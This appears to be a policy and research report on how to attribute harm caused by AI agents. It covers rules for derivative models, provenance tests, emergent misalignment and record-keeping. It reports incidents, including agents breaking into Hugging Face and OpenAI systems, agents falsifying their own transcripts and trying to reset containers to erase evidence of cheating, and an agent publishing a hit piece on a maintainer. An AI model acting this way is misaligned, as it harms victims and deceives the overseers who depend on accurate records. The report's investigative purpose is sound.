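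Companies sometimes exceed the one-third threshold. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user noticed Kimi's name in a model identifier, and Cursor confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson of Cursor said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind the final model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot had, or about nine times the European threshold.

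Moonshot's published figures imply that training Kimi K2.5 took roughly 6×10^24 operations, which would put Composer 2, the model derived from it, at about 2.4×10^25. Neither would then be a frontier model under SB 53. In Europe, only Composer 2 would exceed the 10^25 threshold, because the Commission counts the computation behind any weights that a developer builds on. The company that modified the model would therefore have heavier duties than the company that developed the base model.

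Unlike SB 53, the Commission's guidelines also have rules for merged and distilled models. When a developer merges models, the computation behind all the combined weights counts toward the total. When a developer distills a model, the computation used to generate the student's training data counts unless the data are publicly accessible, but the computation used to train the teacher does not. If merged models share a base, it would be sensible to count that base only once, but the guidelines don't address this.

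According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

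The reasoning behind the line is that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That makes sense for large modifications, but it implies that a provider can foresee the effects of small ones, and the experiments described below give good reason to doubt that.

### How SB 1047 treated derivatives

California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed compute threshold instead of a fraction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzes the June 2024 version, in which fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations produced a new covered model and made whoever did the fine-tuning its developer. Fine-tuning with fewer operations produced a "covered model derivative", for which the base developer remained largely responsible. Before releasing a model, the base developer had to take reasonable safeguards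 against critical harm from its derivatives. It also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that the actions of its models and their derivatives "can be attributed to them".

Under SB 1047, the small company's model would plainly have been a derivative of the 2×10^26 base, so that case is clearer than under the other two. SB 1047 does no better than SB 53 in the other case. The 0.9×10^26 base was not a covered model, and the second company's 2×10^25 operations were too few to make it a developer, so probably neither company would have had any duties.

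Open-source developers disliked this approach because it made them responsible for strangers' modifications. SB 53 doesn't mention derivatives, which avoids that complaint, but it also drops the only provision in any of these texts that required developers to make attribution possible.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

All these rules apply only if we know which base model a derivative came from. In the Composer 2 case, identifying the base model depended on a leftover name that a more careful company would have removed. Researchers have developed several statistical tests for a model's origin that don't depend on the honesty of whoever modified it.

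The most reliable tests of whether one model derives from another compare their weights. Training starts from random numbers, so similar units in two separately trained models would share the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves the units where they were. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other and check whether the positions agree. If the models are unrelated, the matches are in random order, so the researchers can calculate exactly how likely the observed agreement would be by chance.

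Among 21 models with the same architecture, 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related, and the test found all of them. One of the related models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 further, on 37.5% as much text as Llama 2 was originally trained on. If compute grows in proportion to text, this is slightly more than the European one-third threshold. So a modifier can change a model enough to become its provider and still leave the base plainly recognizable in the weights.

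Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units without changing the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that compares two sets of signals within each layer, since any shuffle has to rearrange both in the same way. This test still detected the connection after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also show which layers of a large model a developer used to build a smaller one. It lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee, but in practice its results on unrelated pairs looked like chance.

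An investigator often has no access to the suspect model's weights and can only send it prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), describes a test that compares the next word two models choose after random prompts. If the suspect matches the alleged base significantly more often than it matches any of a set of unrelated models, the test classifies it as a derivative of that base.

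Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, test whether a suspect model descends from a base model by using the fact that models memorize late training examples better than early ones. The base model's developer knows the order of its training examples, which was random. If the suspect model tends to assign higher probability to later examples, that correlation is very hard to explain unless the suspect model descends from the base. A developer could use this test in court without having to judge how similar two unrelated models usually are.

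The newest of the four, by Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, selects 40 multiple-choice questions on which the base model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. It then checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers, which would suggest that it was derived from the base.

| Test | What the tester needs | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
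| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | 210 pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters | Found all 69 related pairs |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | More than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters | Found 80–90% of derivatives; 90–95% of its reported matches were correct |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The order of the base's training data, and the suspect's word probabilities or estimates of them | More than 40 fine-tuned models with 1–12 billion parameters | Odds of chance agreement around 1 in 100 million or lower in all but six cases |
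| Zhang and colleagues | The base's internal scores and the suspect's answers | 770 pairs of models with 1.7–14 billion parameters | Found 87.8% of related pairs, with 1% false positives |

On the same 770 pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that four earlier tests, including the one by Nikolić and colleagues, detected only 7–19% of related pairs at the same false-positive rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the new test's advantage, because in many of the pairs the base received plain text and the derivative received chat-formatted prompts, which sharply lowered the older tests' detection rates. When every model received plain text, the best earlier test detected 81.6% of related pairs and the new one detected 89.8%.

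A 1% false-positive rate can also mislead when an investigator tests many candidate bases. Suppose an investigator doesn't know where a suspect model came from and compares it with its true base and 200 unrelated ones. The test will probably match the true base, but it will also match about two unrelated ones, so any single match has only about a 30% chance of being right. A match is much stronger evidence if there was already a reason to suspect that particular base. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the only basis for attribution or enforcement. Like Nikolić and colleagues, they assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test.

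None of these experiments used a model trained with anywhere near 10^26 operations. There is no obvious reason why descent should be harder to detect in larger models, but a developer facing a penalty would object that the methods had not been tested on them.

The tests also use different definitions of descent. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student as independent of its teacher because it started from its own random weights, while Zhang and colleagues include distilled models among their related pairs. Two models can also match because they share an ancestor, even if neither was derived from the other. A lawyer who wants to show that a model is "a modified copy" needs the kind of test Zhu and colleagues use, and probably some records of how the company trained the model.

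### Whose training produced the tendency

Even when the base model is known, investigators still have to determine who made the derivative dangerous. The most direct way is to run both models on the same transcript. Investigators cut the transcript of the harmful run just before the decisive step and give the earlier part to each model a few hundred times, with the same scaffold and simulated tools.

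Suppose the derivative starts an attack in 60 of 200 runs. If the base model does so in 58, the derivative inherited the tendency, but if the base does so in only two, the modifier's training probably added it. The investigator should also check whether the base can carry out the attack when instructed to. If it can, but almost never starts one itself, then the base developer supplied the ability and the modifier supplied the inclination, and both can be material contributions.

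The method can mislead because the derivative wrote the earlier part of the transcript, and a base model given a half-finished attack may simply continue it. The investigator should therefore also run both models from the beginning of the task. The base should be the version the modifier started from, prompted in the format it was trained on.

Even a clean comparison can hide a joint cause. Suppose the investigator also repeats the fine-tuning on a different base, gives the original base some ordinary fine-tuning, and gets these invented rates of attack:

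| | Ordinary fine-tuning | The modifier's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's base | 0% | 2% |
| The original base | 1% | 30% |

We would blame the modifier for 29 of the 30 percentage points if we compared only the two figures in the bottom row, and the base developer for 28 if we compared only those in the right-hand column. The Shapley method used earlier for the retailer's models assigns 14.5 points to the base and 15.5 to the fine-tuning. For the 2×10^26 base, the modifier would have about half of the responsibility for the risk after doing 0.05% of the training.

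#### Emergent misalignment

Research on fine-tuning suggests that such combinations are realistic. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with code that had a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model gave them about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans.

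Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a security class. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving someone in the examples. The strength of the effect also varied between base models, even with the same data.

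A modifier could do this by accident, for instance by fine-tuning on poorly checked code, and would have no reason to expect the resulting model to advocate enslaving people. The base model's developer could not easily have predicted it either. This is a problem for the European approach, because fine-tuning on 6,000 examples uses far less than a third of the base model's training compute.

Later work suggests that the base model contributes more to the misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports misaligned answers up to 40% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice and similar data, and finds the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identifies patterns of internal activity that grew stronger with the harmful fine-tuning.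 The most important one was also active on text from morally dubious characters in the original training data. On this account, the base model had already learned something like a villainous persona, and the fine-tuning strengthened it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the change.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model that gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. An investigator who shortens or tidies a transcript before testing the base model and the derivative on it could remove such a trigger without noticing, and wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning had not contributed to the conduct.

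#### Subliminal learning

Whoever modifies a model may not be the source of a tendency the modification adds, because training data often come from other models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

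Misalignment, a more worrying trait, spread the same way. The researchers made a teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, and had it write numbers too. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and nobody reading the remaining data could have detected the misalignment. A student trained on that data still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

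The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different bases. It is therefore less of a concern in distillation between rival companies, whose models usually start from different weights, although a student can still copy whatever its teacher's outputs openly display. The risk is greater with open-weight models, because thousands of derivatives share a base and people often train one on the outputs of another. The harmful tendency could then come from a third company's model that shares the same base as the one that acted. Comparing the model that acted with the base would show that the tendency was new, but not where it came from.

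Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that subliminal learning depends on a small number of words or digits in the training data where teachers with different biases would have chosen differently. The effect was also fragile, and paraphrasing the prompts used to generate the data usually suppressed it. It is probably an uncommon cause of harm, but an investigator should still ask the modifier which models generated the training data.

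### A distinct model from the same family

The same questions arise when a single company developed all the versions. OpenAI says the internal model behind the July 19 takeover of its package service belonged to the same family as Astra, its next planned model at the time, but was "a distinct model with different post-training". OpenAI adds that post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the initial training on text, shapes much of a model's behavior.

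The studies of emergent misalignment support that last point, but they don't show that two models with different post-training will behave differently in any particular respect. The July 19 model had different post-training from Astra but may still have had much in common with it. Running Astra through the same exercise, with the same leftover keys accessible, would test whether it behaves the same way.

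By July 23, while containing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had shut down all work with the family of internal research models behind the intrusion. Two days later it also stopped training and running the main model's derivatives. That was sensible, because in an emergency it is better to assume that related models inherit a tendency until tests show otherwise. But a company that shuts down a model's relatives on that assumption would find it hard to argue later that they are safe because they are distinct from it.

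The Commission's guidelines treat versions from one company differently. Everything a provider does to a model after the initial large training run is part of that model's lifecycle, so two versions from the same run would count as one model in Europe, whatever their post-training. SB 53 has no rule on this, and reporting rarely requires one, since a company must report a qualifying incident that pertains to any of its frontier models. The distinction between versions matters more to the public, who will want to know whether the model they are using is the one that broke into something.

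## Identifying the model behind an action

Investigators need to establish which models ran before they can divide responsibility between them. Three parties usually hold the evidence: the victim, the operator (whoever ran the agent) and the provider (the company that ran the model and returned its outputs, often the model's developer). The victim tends to discover the harm first, but its records are the least likely to include a model's name.

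### Who holds which records

The payment processor's logs of the break-in would contain the network addresses that connected to its servers, the credentials the intruder used and the commands that ran. A command that lists the files in a folder is the same whether E, F or a human wrote it, so these logs would rarely show which of them wrote the commands.

| Party | Typical records | What they can establish | What they usually lack |
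|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (the payment processor) | Network addresses, credentials, commands, file access | What happened and when | Prompts and model names |
| Operator (the retailer) | Prompts, outputs, tool calls, routing decisions | Which model the scaffold requested at each step | Proof of which version the provider ran |
| Provider (developer B, or a cloud company that resells E) | Accounts, requests, times, model versions | Which version answered a request, and for which customer | What the operator did with the answer |

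To identify the model, an investigator has to match the three sets of records. Suppose a certain command ran on the processor's server at 2:14 a.m. The retailer's logs might show that the scaffold received exactly that command a second earlier, in reply to a request to E. Developer B's records would then show which version of E answered. Matching the records is not difficult, but it requires three companies to cooperate, and one of them may expect a lawsuit.

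The model's name in the retailer's log can also be wrong. Operators often request a model by a general name that the provider redirects to the newest version. Some scaffolds switch to a backup model when the first is busy. If the scaffold recorded the model it was configured to use instead of the one that replied, the log would list E for a command that a different model wrote. When an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no outside company has a record to check the log against.

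### Tracing the intrusion to OpenAI

Hugging Face had unusually good records but still could not identify the model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used the log to work out the timeline and which credentials the attacker had touched. But the disclosure describes the model as "still not known" and supposes that the attacker either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none. Those were sensible guesses, but the main model turned out to be an unreleased prototype whose developer had switched off its filters.

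The network traffic was a poor guide because the agents worked through other people's services. OpenAI describes a script that agents installed on Hugging Face's servers. Every five seconds, it fetched new commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform, and it uploaded the results there. Tracing that traffic from the compromised server would have led back to Hugging Face.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity around OpenAI's internal package service led the company to an account on a third-party storage platform, where its agents had been leaving files. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It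 also reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package service.

Two unrelated attackers can easily obtain the same leaked credential, so OpenAI was right to conclude from the matching credentials only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname and the storage account are better evidence, since an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use either.

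But all three clues identify only the company, not the model. OpenAI was running the same tests on several models. Agents running on both of the models involved also used a message board where agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials, so a matching credential could not distinguish between the two models either. OpenAI presumably named the two models from its own records of which model each run had used. Hugging Face had no way to check this.

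For a reporting duty, identifying the company may be enough, since SB 53 covers incidents involving any of a developer's frontier models. If some of the candidate models are too small to be frontier models, the company also needs to know whether a frontier model was involved.

According to *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline Hugging Face published on July 27, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion. The logs came from an outside sandbox that the agents were using as a base. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from them and matched these to records from its own platform. Its best evidence therefore came from the attacker's logs, and even those did not identify a model. The timeline's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, also refers throughout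 to "the agent", although about 700 agents took part. That may be shorthand, but logs from a shared base would not necessarily separate one agent from another.

A group of independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI by a different method, and published their findings in September as Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Their investigation began when three people at a startup called Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product. While looking for traces of this, they found links on a public link-shortening site. Each link contained a fragment of code and the address of the next link. One chain of links decoded to a program that scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's package service. The researchers decoded more than 80,000 such payloads, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched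 artifacts from its own investigation.

That confirmation matters because a human attacker who wanted to blame OpenAI could easily have put a reference to a hostname in the code. The payloads are also uncertain evidence of which model acted, because the agents tried to query outside language models through Hugging Face's services. If one had replied, its text could have entered the traces.

### Behavioral fingerprints

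When no log records which model acted, an investigator can look for patterns in the output that differ between models, such as word choice, formatting or code layout. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% expected by chance. Its accuracy stayed above chance even after another model paraphrased, translated or summarized the text. When the candidates were four sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to about 60%.

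The lower figure is probably the better guide for a company trying to identify which of its own models acted. Even the higher figure applies only when the author is among the five candidates. Such a classifier would still pick one of the five if given text from a sixth model, perhaps with great confidence. The experiment also used ordinary answers, which leave more room for a model's habits to show than a list of commands does.

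People who traced stray agents in 2026 relied on cruder evidence. On the German wiki that agents had turned into a message board, roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OAIResearchMar26, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot lists other signs, including traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, page requests from ChatGPT and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits tied to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that its staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. Anyone can call an account OpenAIResearcher, so the names alone are weak evidence. OpenAI's addresses are much harder to fake, but a visit from one shows only that someone or something at the company looked at the page.

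Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a group he belongs to has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. This kind of search works well for finding more traces of the same group of agents, but it is unreliable for identifying the model behind them, because agents running on different models can share instructions and copy one another.

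In the July intrusion, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent that ran commands on a Hugging Face server was copying another agent's method. An investigator who attributed every use of that method to one model would therefore have been wrong about at least one server.

A defender who can still communicate with an agent can test it directly. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its replies with those of known models. It distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. But an agent may not answer its victim's questions during an attack, and most investigations begin after it has stopped running.

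### Which model an interface serves

An investigator may know which service the operator used and still be unsure which model replied. A provider can serve a quantized version of a model to save money, update a model without renaming it, or send some requests to a cheaper model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from an interface with answers from the published weights to test whether both samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected alterations such as quantization and fine-tuning at a median rate of 77.4%. Of 31 commercial Llama services tested in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed in distribution from those of Meta's published weights. Such a difference need not involve dishonesty, but it makes a log entry naming a Llama model weaker evidence of which model produced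 an action than it appears to be.

Occasional substitution is harder to detect. If a provider sends one request in twenty to another model, about 95 of 100 test answers will still come from the right model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests for substitution that rely only on text were limited, especially against subtle changes such as quantization and against providers that try to evade detection.

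A test run in August measures what the interface serves then, which may not be what it served on the night of the break-in. Regular monitoring would help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token (a word or part of a word) and records the probabilities the interface reports. This can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Such a record could show that the model behind a name changed during the week of an incident, but not what replaced it.

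Fine-tuning creates a dilemma for all these methods. A test sensitive enough to detect it will fail to match a fine-tuned model to its base, while a test that tolerates it cannot tell the two apart. The *Stemma* test for related models tolerates fine-tuning, so a match is evidence of a family connection but doesn't establish which member of the family was running.

### Watermarks

A provider can make identification easier in advance by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices. In a scheme from Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each choice, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

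If half the vocabulary is green each time the model picks a token, ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations above that, and the odds of getting it by chance are below one in ten million. A provider that gave each of its models a different key could use this test to tell them apart.

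The watermark depends on the model having several tokens to choose from, and harmful actions often leave few such choices. A program will reject a command with a wrong character, so the watermarking software can't freely swap one token for another. Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark, although a longer text can compensate. In a later study by Kirchenbauer's group, detecting the watermark after people had rewritten the text took about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

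Fine-tuning and quantization matter less here because the provider's software adds this kind of watermark after the model has calculated its probabilities. For the same reason, anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. A watermark can also point to the wrong model. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that training on watermarked text leaves detectable traces in the new model, so a distilled student might produce a faint version of its teacher's watermark.

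### Recomputing the probability of recorded tokens

The most powerful test requires a saved transcript and access to the candidate models. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. An investigator can therefore give each candidate the same context and look up the probability it assigns to the token that came next in the transcript.

Suppose we want to know whether E or F wrote a stretch of text. For each token we take the natural logarithm of its probability under E, subtract the same figure for F, and add up the differences:

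log-likelihood ratio = Σ [ln p(token | context, E) − ln p(token | context, F)]

Say the difference averages 0.05 in E's favor. The unit is called a nat, and 0.05 nats means that a typical token is about 5% more likely under E. That is almost nothing for one token, but the differences accumulate:

| Length of text | Log-likelihood ratio | How many times likelier the text is under E |
|---|---|---|
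| 20 tokens (a short command) | 1 | 2.7 |
| 200 tokens | 10 | 22,000 |
| 2,000 tokens | 100 | About 3 × 10^43 |

If F wrote the text, the chance that the ratio favors E by a factor of k or more is at most 1 in k. A ratio of 22,000 or more would therefore occur in at most 1 in 22,000 texts written by F, provided that the probabilities for F are the ones that F actually used.

That condition is hard to meet because the investigator needs the exact tokens. A rewritten sentence is no longer the model's output, and even identical text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. As with a replay, the investigator also needs the complete context, including any reasoning before the command, and the same version of the weights, which in this case must also run at the same numerical precision.

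A wrong assumption about the sampling settings can also reverse the result. Suppose every choice is between two tokens. E gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and F gives them 80% and 20%. The operator ran E at a temperature of 0.25, which favors the more likely token, so E produced the first token about 84% of the time. An investigator who assumes the standard temperature of 1 will find that the text fits F better, by about 0.13 nats per token. Over 2,000 tokens, the log-likelihood ratio reaches about 250 in favor of the wrong model.

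An investigator should therefore never present a figure like 10^43 to a court as the odds that E did it, because the chance that someone supplied the wrong log file or forgot a setting is far greater than one in 10^43. The ratio also compares only E and F. If another model, G, wrote the text and resembles E more than F, the ratio will favor E just as strongly. To guard against this, the investigator should check whether the text is about as predictable for E as E's own writing normally is.

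If the provider has also saved the random seed, the investigator can apply a stricter test. The seed determines which token the software picks from the probabilities, so the investigator can predict nearly every token rather than only how likely it was. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) presents such a test. Despite small rounding differences between honest runs, it distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

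A victim can rarely use this method, because it has only commands of perhaps 20 tokens each, with no context, and usually can't obtain a closed model's weights. The method is better suited to checking a provider's account of an incident, with a regulator or outside expert supervising while the provider runs the candidate models. In the Hugging Face case, such a check could distinguish the internal model from GPT-5.6 Sol in the steps that OpenAI attributes only to "an agent". But OpenAI would first have to restore access to the internal model, which it cut off after the incident.

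### Operators who use several providers

An operator can make the model behind an action harder to identify just by switching models. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an account that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent behind the account then published a blog post attacking him. Willison (2026) noticed crustacean emoji in the account's profile, a hint that the agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold with a lobster theme. The agent did run on OpenClaw, but OpenClaw works with models from many companies, so the clue did not reveal which model was involved.

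The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. They also said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up. Nobody could verify this, because Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code.

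Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Part of his evidence was that the account had been active for 59 hours without a break, and that its posts used straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement used curly ones and had spelling mistakes. These details help distinguish the agent from its operator, but they would look much the same whichever model had written the post.

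The providers could probably find out more. The post is public and about 1,100 words long, so each provider could search its saved outputs for it. A match would be nearly conclusive, but failing to find one would be weak evidence unless the provider had kept every output. The text is also long enough for the likelihood test, since an average difference of 0.05 nats per token over 1,500 tokens would give a log-likelihood ratio of 75. However, the context is missing. The operator published the file that set the agent's personality, but Shambaugh warns that it could be invented, and the agent's instructions allowed it to rewrite the file. Even if the providers identified the model that wrote the post, a different model could have researched Shambaugh.

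In a second case, the operator accidentally left much better evidence. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or possibly a small group, who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. The attacker stored attack plans, victims' settings and the source code of custom tools on a server that anyone could read. Amazon's investigators concluded from these files that the attacker had used models from at least two commercial providers.

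The attacker used one of the two services to write most of the tools and plan the attacks, and the other for extra help with moving around inside a particular victim's network. In one instance, the attacker submitted the complete internal layout of a victim's network, with working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more systems. AWS does not name either provider or its models.

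The victims' records would have been of little help in identifying the model, because the attacker guessed weak or commonly reused passwords and then relied on well-known tools that legitimate security testers also use. The custom code had signs of AI authorship, such as comments that repeated the name of the function below them. Many models write such comments, so they are stronger evidence that a model helped than of which model it was.

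The attacker directed the work, so the case probably falls outside SB 53's clause on autonomous conduct, but it shows how little each provider might see. The first provider would have a long history of requests for tools and plans, and the second would have a few questions about a network. Neither could tell from its own records how much the other's model had contributed. Amazon could see how the work was divided only because the attacker had left the server open.

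## How complete and reliable the records are

Replaying a scaffold, comparing token probabilities and tracing stolen credentials all depend on records that software made during the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic had much better records of their 2026 incidents than most companies would have, but both sets had gaps. In OpenAI's case, some agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### What a usable record contains

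The table lists what an investigator needs after an incident with many agents, and what the outside researchers had when they studied the intrusion into Hugging Face.

| What to record | What it is needed for | What the researchers had |
|---|---|---|
| Every input and output | Replaying a decision, or testing which model wrote a text | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing some activity |
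| Tool calls, the commands that really ran, and the results | Connecting a model's output with what happened to a computer | Tool calls and results, a few of them falsified |
| Raw reasoning | Judging what the model was trying to do | Raw reasoning in every transcript |
| Exact model version and settings | Identification and replay | Which of two models each agent ran on, but no way to run the main one |
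| Time of each action | Establishing who acted first | Approximate start and end times for each agent |
| Links between agents | Tracing whose discovery or instruction another agent used | A copy of the message board, without verified authors |
| Storage that agents cannot alter | Trusting everything else | Transcripts that agents apparently failed to edit afterwards, and a board on a service that agents had taken over |

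OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of each action with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for steps where the agent happened to be shown the time, for example in a website's reply, and assumed that the steps in between took equally long. They tested this method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the test favored stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The method is accurate enough to place the discovery of the credentials a day before the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, but too imprecise for the example of E and F, whose commands arrived one second apart.

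The researchers also had to work to recover the links between agents, because any agent could post on the board under any name. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact actions that wrote them and found a likely author for six more. Their records therefore covered nearly all the agents, but not everything those agents did.

### How records are lost

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches that limit, many scaffolds replace the earlier text with a summary, a process called context compaction. If the operator keeps only the current text, the earlier text is lost. If the operator keeps the full history but not the summaries, an investigator cannot tell what text the model had when it acted.

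Anthropic (2026) analyzed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking exercises that were meant to be offline. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a run of almost 1,900 actions, in which the scaffold twice compacted the context, replacing earlier material with a summary. Anthropic later paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that it might be rose from almost none just before the second compaction to about 40% just after it. These answers may not show what the model believed, but an investigator who replays a late decision with the full history instead of the summary may get a different result.

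Container resets also erased part of the record at OpenAI. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run, and some containers restarted from an earlier state. Each restart erased the activity since that state from both the transcript and the agent's memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent found its own messages there and did not remember sending them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of what agents did after finding the board.

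The losses are a more serious problem because they may not be random. Some agents tried to trigger resets on purpose, to remove evidence that they had cheated. The researchers had seen no successful attempt by July 13. They point out that a successful reset could have erased the evidence that it had worked, although the agents' long history of failures makes this less likely.

Several providers also withhold a model's raw reasoning and give customers only a summary, often written by another model, so an operator such as the retailer cannot save the original text. A summary may be enough to follow the model's plan, but it can leave out a passing doubt. Without the raw text, investigators cannot run the token-probability test on the reasoning, and they lack part of the context needed to test the text that followed.

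Providers also commonly delete customers' inputs and outputs after a fixed period, often 30 days. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store them after it has answered. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such a contract. But if the retailer had one with developer B and then lost its own logs, nobody could establish what E had written. Time limits matter because people can take a long time to notice an incident. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, and the company found it in August.

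Logs sometimes fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI (2026) reported on its status page that a missing setting had stopped part of its business platform from recording administrative events, such as the creation of API keys (codes that let software use a model). The fault lasted from November 2025 until February 19, 2026, when OpenAI fixed it after a customer reported it. These logs did not contain prompts or answers. OpenAI could rebuild many of the entries from other data, but not the field that recorded who had acted. If an agent had misused a key created in those months, the customer might have known that the key existed but been unable to prove who created it.

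### Falsified tool calls

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print REAL, but the recorded result is SPOOFTEST. In the most advanced cases, a different command ran instead of the one in the transcript. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognize.

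The agents believed that software would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their exercises in the permitted way, and they wanted to fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check. In the cases the researchers saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts wrote about the scoring software, not people. A false entry misleads a human reader just as well, though the agents' focus on software may matter to the question of intent.

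The count of ninety-six is a minimum, because an early search for deception missed the falsification entirely, and a later search designed to find it missed a case involving PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board. More skillful falsification would also be harder to spot. The researchers argue that tampering without leaving a trace is far more advanced than the crude tests they saw, and that they would have expected to find something in between. This seems right for the days they studied, though they could not rule out missed cases. The argument is weaker for the following week, when agents got further into OpenAI's systems.

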